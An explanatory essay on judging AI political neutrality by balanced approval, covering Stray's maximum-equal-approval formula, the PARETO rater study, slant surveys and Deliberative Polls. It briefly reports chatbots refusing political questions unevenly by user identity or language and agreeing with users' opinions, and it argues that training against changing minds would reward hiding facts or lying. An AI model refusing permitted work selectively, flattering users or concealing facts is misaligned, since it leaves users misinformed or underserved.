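# Informed or uninformed approval as the test of political neutrality in AI

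## What does it mean to judge an AI's neutrality by approval?

An AI system is politically neutral, roughly, if its answers do not favour one political position over the others. Chatbots have become a common source of political information, and governments and AI companies now demand neutrality or test for it, but they do not agree on how to recognise it. One proposal is an approval test, in which people who disagree politically judge an answer. The answer counts as neutral if the opposing camps approve of it about equally and no other answer would please them both more. Their approval may depend on how much they know about the issue.

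In a large survey about AI answers, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*) used a question from Reddit about how raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour would benefit anyone. Suppose a chatbot replies with one paragraph on the pay of low earners and another on employers who may cut jobs or hours, and a researcher asks two people to rate the answer. One supports the raise, sees the paragraph about jobs as employers' propaganda and marks the answer down. The other opposes the raise, thinks the answer states the worry about jobs plainly and marks it up. Judged by these two ratings, the answer leans against the raise.

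Suppose both raters first read the same briefing, which estimates how much the raise would increase incomes and how many jobs would be lost, and gives each side's best argument from those estimates. The supporter may find that the chatbot's paragraph about jobs describes a real dispute, and rate the answer higher. The opponent may notice that the answer left out the strongest evidence against the raise, and rate it lower. Their ratings would then have changed even though the chatbot's answer and their own views on the minimum wage had not. The briefing could also change neither rating, or make both raters harsher.

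### Why simpler definitions fail

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that requiring an AI to state only true things is too weak a test, because a writer can deceive with facts alone by leaving out important ones, picking unrepresentative examples, or casting doubt on inconvenient sources. A chatbot could answer the minimum wage question by accurately reporting every study that found job losses and no others. *JANUS* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of distortion in language models, draws on psychological research showing that equivalent descriptions of the same choice can lead people to different judgements, that the order of arguments affects how important they seem, and that people use true statements strategically to create false impressions, a practice known as paltering.

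Refusing to answer is still a decision, and developers make it differently for different people. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a randomly chosen political identity during small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Google's Gemma refused everyone, while Anthropic's Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost nobody else. Every system went along with the user's opinion about pineapple on pizza, so Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy and not a missing ability. Refusals can also vary by language. Timoneda cites an earlier finding that Google's consumer chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 percent in English. Even when a system refuses all users equally,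 they don't get the information they needed.

A more appealing rule would let a chatbot discuss politics as long as it didn't change anyone's political views. Stray describes a 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues in which conversations with several models made people of all political orientations up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had instructed the models to persuade. A developer could repeat such an experiment, adjusting the model after each round until the average shift in voting intentions fell to zero.

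Suppose learning a fact would reasonably change a user's vote. Training that penalises a model for changing users' minds would penalise it for mentioning the fact and reward it for hiding the fact, arguing against it or lying about it, because the training signal records only whether a mind changed, not why. Stray points to the same flaw in an older problem from robotics. If designers penalise a robot for every change to its surroundings, the robot has an incentive to resist changes that people make. People sometimes ought to change their minds, and a news source that could never lead them to do so would be a bad one.

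People can trust an AI that also persuades them. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide, built on nonpartisan data, that researchers tested on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas in 2024. Users rated the guide accurate and unbiased, and the candidates they chose matched their policy preferences better than those chosen by voters who used their preferred source of election information. Under a ban on influence, this better match would count against the guide.

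This argument rules out defining a neutral AI as one that never changes anyone's mind. It does not show that any particular instance of persuasion is fair, so a definition of neutrality still needs a way to tell argument from manipulation.

Perhaps no definition of neutrality can succeed completely. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that every available stance favours somebody, because the moderate position is itself political and inaction helps whichever side is already stronger. They conclude that developers can only approximate neutrality, and they offer eight techniques for doing so, each with drawbacks. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing or presenting all reasonable viewpoints. Others apply to a whole system, such as treating every user alike, and one applies to the market, where many differently biased systems might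 balance each other. The approval test is compatible with this conclusion because it ranks answers against one another, and one answer can come closer to neutrality than others without being free of every bias.

### From Wikipedia's policy to a survey question

Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, published a proposal called "maximum equal approval" in February 2025. Under this proposal, an AI asked about a controversial topic should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on every side. Stray presents this as a way to quantify Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

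Jimmy Wales, a founder of Wikipedia, wrote in the original statement of its neutrality policy that an article should present ideas and facts so that "both supporters and opponents can agree". The two sides need to agree only on the description of their dispute, not on the issue itself. A later, longer version of the policy treats whether writers can achieve this as an empirical question, and Stray's approach is to take that literally and run the survey.

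Wales added a restriction that Stray's version omits. Some ideologues will accept nothing except a forceful statement of their own opinion, so Wales aimed only for text agreeable to "essentially rational people who may differ on particular points". Stray's approval test counts everyone on a side, including ideologues and people who have never thought about the matter. Wikipedia's policy has since changed. Sanger complains in *Revive the original neutrality policy* that the site he co-founded once promised to represent all sides of a dispute and now promises to represent the significant views that reliable sources have published. The newer wording makes a position's inclusion depend on publications, whereas Stray's proposal makes it depend on how many people hold the position.

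Other researchers judge neutrality without consulting the political sides at all. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) turns the encyclopedic standard into eight requirements, including proportionate coverage and an even tone, and has language models score articles against them. When the researchers removed the requirements from the instructions and repeated part of the test, about 86 percent of the scores stayed exactly the same, so the models were probably relying on a notion of neutrality they already had. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) bases its editorial standards on interviews with senior experts, and an answer that meets them is judged to have "approximate neutrality". These methods are cheaper to repeat than a survey of partisans, but they give a side that feels misrepresented no say in the result.

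The wording of the survey question matters. In the 2025 proposal, the question was "does it fairly represent your view, among others?", which Stray distinguished from "is this the text you want?". A committed opponent of the minimum wage can say yes to the first question about a text that gives half its space to the case for a raise, but might well prefer a text that leaves that case out. In *Politically Neutral AI*, a research plan from June 2025, Stray (2025) kept close to the original wording, proposing to ask people whether the answer "includes a fair representation of your view".

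The large study that followed asked raters about fairness, bias and whether their view was included, but its main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", which is closer to the question Stray had first set aside. Stray and colleagues defend the choice because ratings on the different statements are correlated. Still, a person can dislike an answer they find fair, and "approval" can mean either liking an answer or finding it fair.

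### The formula

For a question *x* and an answer *y*, let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) be the approval score from one side and *s*₂(*x*, *y*) the score from the other. An approval score is the average approval that a side gives the answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Stray and colleagues compute it from a five-point scale, counting strong disagreement with the statement as 0, disagreement as 0.25, and so on up to 1 for strong agreement. (The 2025 proposal used the percentage of each side that approves. An average carries less information in one respect, since a score of 0.5 can come from a side that is indifferent or from a side that is half delighted and half appalled.)

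The definition then works in two steps. The first keeps only the answers on the Pareto frontier, a term from economics. An answer is on the frontier if no alternative pleases one side more without pleasing the other less. The second step picks, from the answers that remain, the one with the smallest gap between the two scores:

*y*\* = arg min |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|, where *y* ranges over the Pareto frontier

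That answer is the one of maximum equal approval. With invented scores for the minimum wage question, the steps look like this:

| Answer | Supporters, *s*₁ | Opponents, *s*₂ | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the raise | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 | Yes |
| Leans towards the raise | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.12 | Yes |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Argues against the raise | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.32 | Yes |
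| Declines to answer | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | No |

Both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer to the refusal, so the first step eliminates the refusal and the two-paragraph answer wins. Without that step, the refusal would win because it has the smallest gap in approval, and the test could reward text that everyone dislikes equally.

In theory there is exactly one winner, which can be seen on a graph with *s*₁ along the bottom and *s*₂ up the side. Answers with equal approval lie on the diagonal, the line *s*₁ = *s*₂. If one answer has approval of 0.5 from both sides and another has 0.6 from both, the first cannot be on the frontier, because both sides approve of the second more. The same holds for any two points on the diagonal, so the frontier can meet it at most once. Along the frontier, one side's approval rises only if the other's falls, so the line slopes downwards from the end that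 one side prefers to the end that the other prefers. If the frontier has no breaks and its ends lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, it has to cross the diagonal.

For that last condition, Stray and colleagues ask only that some answers score higher with the first side and some with the second, but strictly, those answers must also lie on the frontier. If one side distrusted AI so deeply that it scored every good answer lower than the other side did, the whole frontier could lie on one side of the diagonal, even if some poor answer lay on the other. The formula would still return the frontier answer with the smallest gap, but approval would not be equal. This problem is mostly theoretical, because in the study, answers written for one side did score higher with that side, on average over the issues.

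In practice, nobody can test every possible answer. Stray and colleagues compared eight answers to each question and picked the best, which they call the empirical version of maximum equal approval. A ninth might have done better. With so few answers, there may be none that both sides approve of equally, and then the winner can depend on the rule used to pick it. Suppose the frontier holds just two answers, one scoring 0.60 and 0.62 with the two sides and the other 0.75 and 0.61. A rule that minimises the gap between the scores would choose the first, while a rule that maximises the score of the less satisfied side would choose the second. Stray and colleagues tried a rule like the latter, and another that uses the ratio of the scores, and found that the winners in their data changed little.

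Stray and colleagues favour equal approval, even when one side may have better arguments or more members, because they see neutrality as a way to keep the trust of both sides, as it is for mediators. They think one information source that everyone trusts is better than several that hostile camps trust separately. They also draw on the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should choose rules without knowing which position in society they will occupy. Someone who did not know which side they would be on would have no reason to favour either.

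The main objection to equal approval is that real conflicts are unequal, and treating the strong and the weak alike keeps things as they are. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a small side as much weight as a large one, that favouring one side would drive the other away, and that people often disagree about which side has the power. The first reply helps only where the weaker side is also the smaller one. Stray and colleagues accept that unequal weights may sometimes be right, but leave the matter to later work.

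### Who counts as a side

The approval test divides raters into sides separately on each issue, although people usually think of American political bias as a matter of left and right. Stray and colleagues chose 20 policy issues that depend on values and looked for a "canonical question" for each, meaning a survey question that captures the main disagreement. For gun control, they compared three questions that pollsters had asked over many years. They chose the one that contrasts the right to own guns with control of gun ownership, which had appeared in 39 surveys between 1993 and 2024, and adapted its wording. Each rater answers the canonical question before seeing the AI's answer, and that reply alone determines the rater's side. A rater can therefore be on the liberal side about guns and the conservative side about the death penalty. Each rater answered for four issues, and most took a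 mix of liberal and conservative sides.

Dividing opinion into two sides is a simplification. On abortion, the study groups people who would make it illegal in all cases with people who would make it illegal in most, though they might want quite different things from an answer. The formula extends to more sides, but someone has to decide which positions to include. Stray considers a position significant when many people hold it or when it has consequences for many. Belief in a flat earth would not normally qualify, though Stray would include the best arguments for it if the user shared the belief or a serious policy dispute came to depend on it. Stray and colleagues mention a statistical method that could make the choice less arbitrary. It divides a population into a fixed number of clusters. With four clusters, for example, it guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes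 up at least a quarter of the people. The method includes positions because people hold them, regardless of how good the arguments are.

### Three kinds of approval

The formula for the scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ includes the question, the answer and the side, but not what the raters have read beforehand. Approval can therefore mean at least three things. Raw approval is what a rater gives on reading the answer, without added information or discussion. Informed approval comes after the rater has received balanced information on the issue. Deliberated approval comes after the rater has received that information and discussed the issue with people who disagree. The best-known way to create the conditions for deliberated approval is the Deliberative Poll, which surveys a random sample before and after its members read balanced briefings, discuss the issue and question experts.

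Stray and colleagues measured raw approval. Each of their 7,434 raters, all in the United States, rated four answers, each shown with its question, in a survey of about twelve minutes. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. Raw approval can still draw on knowledge, because raters bring what they already know and can learn from the answer itself. After reading an answer about the minimum wage, one rater commented, "I didn't think of it that way before."

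Stray and colleagues' reasons for the test support different kinds of approval. If neutrality exists to keep both sides' trust, raw approval seems the natural measure, because almost nobody studies a briefing before opening a chatbot. But Stray and colleagues also rely on raters to check the content. They expect people to withhold approval when an answer makes a weak case for their own side or a manipulative one for the other, and they hope this will make answers more factual. Informed approval seems better for this purpose, because raters can only object to what they notice. Someone who has never heard of a study will not notice its absence, and an answer that misleads through selection contains no false sentences. Every side has some well-informed members who would object, but averaging the ratings gives their objections weight only in proportion to their number.

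The choice also affects who is on each side. A rater's side depends on their answer to the canonical question, and a briefing or discussion may change that answer. Anyone running the test with informed approval has to decide whether to sort raters before or after the briefing or discussion, and the two procedures can produce different averages from the same ratings.

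## What do opposing sides approve without any briefing?

Two large American studies have measured how people react to an AI's political answers when nobody briefs them first. Stray and colleagues measured approval and released their data in May 2026 as PARETO. A year earlier, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had asked raters whether answers seemed slanted.

### How the PARETO study worked

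Stray and colleagues included loaded questions in their test because people often put them to chatbots. For each of the 20 issues, they collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit, two at each of five levels from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" counts as neutral, and "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" counts as against. When a Reddit user had only made an argument, the researchers turned it into a question and kept close to the user's words.

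Each of the 200 questions received eight answers, 1,600 in all. Five were default answers, written without any instruction about stance, from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and one balanced answer. The one-sided answers state their arguments as facts, without phrases such as "supporters say". To write the balanced answer, GPT-5.4 cut the two one-sided answers down to paragraphs of equal length, then added a short opening and a closing paragraph about the trade-offs. The supporters' paragraph came first for half the questions on each issue. Answers were about 150 words long, and the researchers removed bold type and headings so that raters would not judge the layout.

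The raters came from Prolific, a platform for paid online surveys. Stray and colleagues aimed for 45 percent conservatives, 40 percent liberals and 15 percent moderates, and had to raise the pay from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. Each rater saw one question and one answer on each of four randomly chosen issues, and nobody told them which model wrote the answer. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements, five about the answer and two about whether they would trust and use the AI. They also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked.

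The study collected 208,152 ratings, but few for each answer. The 7,434 raters read four answers each, so each answer had about 19 readers, or roughly nine from each side if the sides were equal. That is too few to score a single answer reliably. Stray and colleagues instead averaged over the ten questions on an issue. When they report that the balanced answer won on gun control, for example, they mean that the balanced answers to ten different questions did best on average. The results therefore compare ways of writing an answer, and any particular answer could do better or worse.

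### Which answers both sides approved

The table shows approval scores averaged over the 20 issues. A rater's side can differ from issue to issue. The last two columns count the issues on which each kind of answer reached the Pareto frontier and the issues on which it was the answer of maximum equal approval among the eight.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
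|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 issues | 12 issues |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

The balanced answer, which gave each side a paragraph of equal length, won on 12 of 20 issues (60 percent). Equal length did not guarantee this, since one side might have distrusted AI more or thought the model had made that side's case badly. A default answer won on the other eight issues, so equal paragraphs are a good way to win approval but not always the best one.

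On the study's scale, 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means agreement. The balanced answer's scores are about three quarters of the way from neutral to agreement. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, though 0.60 is less than halfway to agreement. Even an answer that argued only the rater's own side averaged about 0.75, so there was little room for higher scores. The best answers on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech reached 0.70 with both sides. High approval from both sides was harder to get on abortion and health care.

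Grok's row shows why an average gap is a poor measure of neutrality. Its default answer has the same gap as the balanced answer, 0.01, but it reached the frontier on only one issue. The gap was also small partly because opposite leanings cancelled out. Grok did better with the liberal side on abortion, affirmative action and universal basic income, and better with the conservative side on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy.

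The other four defaults scored higher with liberals on average, and GPT's had the widest gap. But on school vouchers and hate speech, most of the defaults scored higher with the conservative side. Loaded questions also lowered approval, especially of default answers, so a test that used only politely worded questions would probably overstate how well the models do in use.

### The price of balance

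Raters give the highest approval to answers that take their own side. Their approval of the balanced answer is only 0.06 lower, or about 8 percent, at 0.68 instead of 0.74 for conservatives and 0.69 instead of 0.75 for liberals. Stray and colleagues treat this difference as a rough measure of how tempted people would be to leave a balanced chatbot for one that agrees with them, and by that measure the temptation is small on most issues.

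The drop in approval is much larger on a few issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving money from the police to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to raters who disapprove of including the other side at all, and they rule out bias because the two paragraphs always have the same length. But equal length does not ensure equal quality. The closing paragraph could also have contributed to the drop on abortion, because it describes the dispute as a matter of trade-offs, and someone who thinks abortion is killing may not accept that description. An experiment that removed the closing paragraph could test this.

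A briefing might reduce the loss if raters dislike the other side's paragraph because its arguments are new to them and sound made up. It would do less for raters who know the arguments well and think nobody should repeat them. The approval score is the same in both cases.

### How the wording changes the result

All these figures use the statement "I approve of this AI response". Ratings on the other four statements about the answer rise and fall with ratings on this one. Earlier research found the same pattern in news, where readers' judgements of accuracy, fairness, balance and completeness behave like a single overall impression, although the four concepts are different.

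Approval and fairness ratings can be correlated and still have different averages. Approval is about 8 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that favours the rater's own side, while agreement that the answer "is fair" is at most 2 percent lower. Many people seem to like a balanced answer less than a favourable one but still consider it fair. For anyone asking whether a chatbot would lose users by being balanced, the fairness ratings are more reassuring than the approval ratings.

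The 2 percent can also be read as a reason for concern, because raters thought an answer that gave only their own side's arguments, stated as facts, was about as fair as one that gave both sides' arguments. A side's fairness ratings are therefore weak evidence that an answer includes the opposing case. The approval test has to rely on the opposing side to object, as it did in this study, where one-sided answers scored below 0.5 among the people they argued against.

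The wording made little difference to the pattern. Under every statement, the balanced answer averaged above 0.60 with both sides, and every default answer except Grok's did better with liberals. None of the five statements exactly matches the question Stray proposed in 2025. "This AI response includes my view" comes closest, but it leaves out fairness, so a rater could agree with it and still think the answer caricatured their view.

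### What the raters were reacting to

The written comments suggest some reasons for the scores. Stray and colleagues took comments from cases where a rater's average over all seven statements was at least 0.75 (37 percent of cases) or at most 0.25 (8 percent). They used a language model to draft lists of common reasons, edited the lists by hand, and had a model mark which comments gave which reasons.

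Raters who liked a balanced answer mostly praised how it was written. Of their comments, 88 percent mentioned a respectful, neutral tone, 72 percent clear and concise writing, and 66 percent the even-handed presentation. Only 13 percent mentioned factual accuracy and 3 percent evidence. Among those who disliked a balanced answer, 12 percent complained that it lacked evidence, and 5 percent that it picked favourable facts or left out contrary ones.

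Selective use of facts is among the faults that raters mentioned least. These numbers only weakly support the hope that raters will check the content of answers, though a 150-word answer has little room for evidence and people don't write down everything they notice.

Of the comments from people who disliked a balanced answer, 45 percent called it one-sided. Only 4 percent of readings of balanced answers got such low marks, compared with 14 percent for one-sided answers. Some of the complaints may reflect the hostile media effect, the tendency of committed partisans to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Others may come from raters who saw that their side's paragraph really was weaker, and scores alone can't distinguish these two causes.

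Not every rater wanted balance. One rejected a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Another liked Grok's answer on gun control for stating its position straight away. In about a fifth of the favourable comments on default answers, raters praised the AI for taking a reasoned stance.

### Asking about slant instead

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked the narrower question of which AI answers Americans see as politically biased. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to Harrison's *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (2025). The Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of the answers, 18 each, without knowing which models had produced them. Grimmer explains in Fox Business'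 *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* that raters said which of two answers was more biased, or whether both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias.

On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Harrison reports that Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The Democrats' view is stronger evidence because they had no partisan reason to object. The slant varied considerably between models. Fox Business reports an average slant of −0.17 for OpenAI's o3, where a negative number means towards the Democrats. Raters saw a Democratic slant in o3 on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and raters saw no slant on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three.

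PARETO agrees with this on the general direction but not on Grok. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when he, Westwood and Grimmer repeated their study with models released by late summer 2025, Grok was rated the most left-slanted. In PARETO it was the only default without a clear liberal lean. The model may have changed between the two studies. The methods also differ. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall divide raters by party and ask about slant, while PARETO divides them by their position on each issue and asks about approval. Nobody has run both tests on the same answers, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results is due to the method.

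The earlier study also tried to reduce slant by instructing the models to be neutral. Perceived slant fell, particularly among Republicans, according to the Polarization Research Lab. Similarly, in PARETO, conservatives' approval rose from 0.60 for GPT's default answer to 0.68 for its balanced one, while liberals' approval fell from 0.72 to 0.69. In both studies, the gain went mainly to the side that the default had served worse.

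It is less clear what the neutral instruction changed. Harrison notes that the new answers more often contained words such as "complex" and phrases such as "careful consideration". One of them, Google's answer on the death penalty, also presented strong arguments from both sides. Cautious wording and fuller content appeared together, so either could explain the lower slant. The PARETO comments about tone suggest that wording explains at least part of it, and a chatbot can adopt a careful tone without being any fairer in what it includes.

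The two studies seem to disagree about whether people want neutrality at all. Hall told the Washington Post that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their party, as Schaul (2026) reports in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* In PARETO, raters gave their highest approval to answers that took their side. The difference may come from how the researchers sorted the answers. Hall compares quality ratings for answers that raters judged slanted and unslanted, but people may be less likely to notice a slant they agree with, so some of the "unslanted" answers may have favored the rater's side. Stray and colleagues avoided this problem by setting each answer's stance in their instructions to the model. Their figures are the better guide to how much approval an answer loses by being balanced, though they tested only one way of writing a one-sided answer.

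### What the raters did not have

Neither study gave raters a briefing, evidence to check the answers against, or anyone to discuss them with. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's raters had slightly more information because they saw two answers to the same question. Harrison describes an answer from a model made by the Chinese technology company Alibaba that argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A rater who had never thought about deterrence might notice the omission if the other answer mentioned it. In PARETO, each rater saw a single answer on an issue and had to spot omissions from memory.

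Hall concedes in Harrison's article that statements users consider neutral may be factually incorrect, and that correct statements may not seem neutral to them. This is less of a problem in both studies because they concentrated on questions where people disagree more about values than about facts. But people who disagree about the minimum wage for moral reasons can still be wrong about how many jobs a raise would eliminate.

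PARETO could still provide evidence about informed approval if it recorded which raters knew more, but it doesn't. The appendices list age, sex, ethnicity, employment and whether the rater is a student, but not level of education, results from a politics quiz or how closely raters follow the news. Student status is the nearest substitute, but a poor one, because it puts an economics professor in the same group as someone who left school at 16.

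Stray and colleagues checked whether these characteristics predict ratings and found small effects, almost all statistically indistinguishable from zero. But their regression would have missed differences in which kind of answer people prefer, because it adds one fixed amount to a rater's scores for each characteristic, whatever kind of answer the person is rating. Suppose that students rated balanced answers 0.05 higher than other people did and rated an equal number of one-sided answers 0.05 lower. The two differences would cancel, and the regression would show no effect of being a student, even though students and other raters could disagree about which answer was neutral.

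## How do opinions change after balanced information and discussion?

The PARETO survey can't show how its raters would have scored the same answers after a briefing. The closest evidence comes from Deliberative Polls, which measure opinions about policies, not AI answers. Policy opinions still matter to the approval test because they determine which side a rater is on and probably affect what the rater wants an answer to include.

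### How a Deliberative Poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, devised the Deliberative Poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal* (Fishkin and Luskin, 2005) describes the procedure. Organisers first interview a random sample of people about their opinions, as in an ordinary poll, and then invite them to a weekend of discussion. Those who accept receive a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with different stakes in the issue usually checks it for balance and accuracy.

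At the event, organisers assign participants to small groups at random, so most groups have a mix of opinions. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil, encourages quiet members, restrains talkative ones and makes sure the group considers every major argument in the briefing. Each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answer them in front of all the participants. Unlike a jury, the groups never vote or try to reach a verdict. At the end, everyone answers the original questions again on a confidential questionnaire.

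Many Deliberative Polls also have a control group, a separate sample that answers the same questions without the briefing or discussion. Suppose support for a proposal rises by 12 points among the participants and by 3 points in the control group, perhaps because of something in the news. The estimated effect of taking part is then 9 points.

Participants usually learn a lot. Before Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, the share of participants who knew how a prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16 to 73 percent. In Denmark, before a referendum on the euro, researchers also surveyed participants as they arrived for the weekend. During the weeks at home, supporters of the euro had mostly learned facts in its favour, and opponents facts against it. Over the weekend, each camp learned the facts it had avoided. This is only one poll, but it suggests that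 people who read up on an issue by themselves may become better informed while learning mostly facts that support their own side.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas at a Deliberative Poll called America in One Room. NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them and a control group of 844. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the weekend.

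In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) focus on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale, at least 15 percent of Republicans had chosen the other, and most members of each party leaned toward the end chosen by their party's extreme group. They report that the parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals, and significantly so on 19, though the averages in their tables show the gap narrowing on 23. The table below gives average ratings for five of the proposals.

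| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

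The parties could move closer while shifting in the same direction. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, while Democratic opposition to doing so grew from 58 to 75 percent. The gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further than Democrats. Both parties also became more favourable to the trade agreement, with Republican support rising from 23 to 62 percent. The gap on that proposal did not change significantly, but Fishkin and colleagues include it among the 19 because the parties ended up on the same side.

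Democrats and Republicans both moved against the minimum wage increase. Democratic support fell from 82 to 59 percent, partly because participants worried that a single national figure would ignore local differences, and Republican opposition rose from 63 to 71 percent. If a researcher ran an approval test on this issue and sorted raters by their views after such a weekend, there would be fewer supporters, and they would be people who still favoured the increase after hearing the case against it.

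When researchers select proposals because the parties are far apart on them, some narrowing in the next survey could be due to chance. The control group helps to rule this out. On 20 of the 26 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer together among participants than in the control group. Participants who began at 0 or 10 also moved closer to their opposites on all 26. People at the ends of the scale can only move inwards, but these participants moved further than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes.

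Fishkin and colleagues think the parties converged because many participants had formed their opinions after hearing only their own side's arguments. This would explain why the parties moved significantly closer on only five of the other 21 proposals. They ended slightly further apart on the Green New Deal.

The weekend also made Democrats and Republicans feel warmer toward each other. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Both ratings were still low, but ratings in the control group barely changed. Some of PARETO's raters marked down balanced answers for including the other side at all, and people who dislike their opponents less might object less to reading their arguments.

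### Do the changes last?

The changes in opinion after a weekend of deliberation mostly did not last. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the participants and the control group again in July 2020, ten months after the weekend. They combined each person's ratings of 26 proposals into a score from 0, the most liberal, to 10, the most conservative. On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 by July. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell back to 4.34. On health care, most of the change lasted, but it had been small. Compared with the control group, the effects on policy opinions appeared to vanish in the long term. The participants' warmer feelings towards the other party also faded.

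The participants' interest in politics lasted longer. They followed the 2020 campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think that their political opinions were worth listening to. They had also become more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they must have learned it afterwards.

In October 2020, a year after the weekend of deliberation, 59.5 percent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 percent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 percent of the control group. The raw difference is a poor measure of the effect of deliberation, because the participants had been more liberal than the control group from the start and fewer of them were Republicans. After adjusting for such differences, Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the opinion changes over the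 weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, though other effects of the weekend may have added to this.

Changes in opinion lasted better after a later online event on election rules. At the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* event on democratic reform, support for restoring the vote to people leaving prison after a felony conviction rose from 50 to 65 percent, and was still 58 percent three months later. Among Republicans, it rose from 35 to 57 percent, then fell to 48 percent. The organisers describe only the changes in policy views that were still significant compared with the control group, so their account doesn't show how often changes faded. Participants in the first event were also surveyed again after ten months rather than three, and had gone home to a bitter presidential campaign.

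Fishkin and colleagues argue that it does not matter much for a public consultation if changes in opinion fade, because the purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, they say, people return to their usual friends and news sources. This is a reasonable defence if a government wants advice on one decision, but a chatbot answers people who have not just spent a weekend on the subject. If approval behaves like policy opinions, a developer could not brief a panel of raters once and still treat them as informed a year later.

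### Is it the briefing or the discussion?

A Deliberative Poll combines so many elements that its results alone can't show which of them changes people's minds. The answer matters for the approval test because briefing raters is far cheaper than organising discussions.

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues report an experiment they built into a 2002 Deliberative Poll in New Haven, Connecticut. The 132 participants received briefings on two local issues: the future of the airport and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Half the groups discussed revenue sharing first, and the other half discussed the airport first. Everyone filled in the questionnaire between the two sessions, when all the groups had received the briefing on revenue sharing but only half had discussed it.

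The researchers scored attitudes to revenue sharing from −1 to 1, with higher scores meaning a preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over full local control. The half that had discussed the issue moved 0.31 towards sharing, while the other half barely moved (−0.01). After the second half discussed it too, they moved 0.32 towards sharing. Discussing the airport had no such clear effect. Participants who had discussed it moved by 0.17 and those who had not moved by 0.09, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

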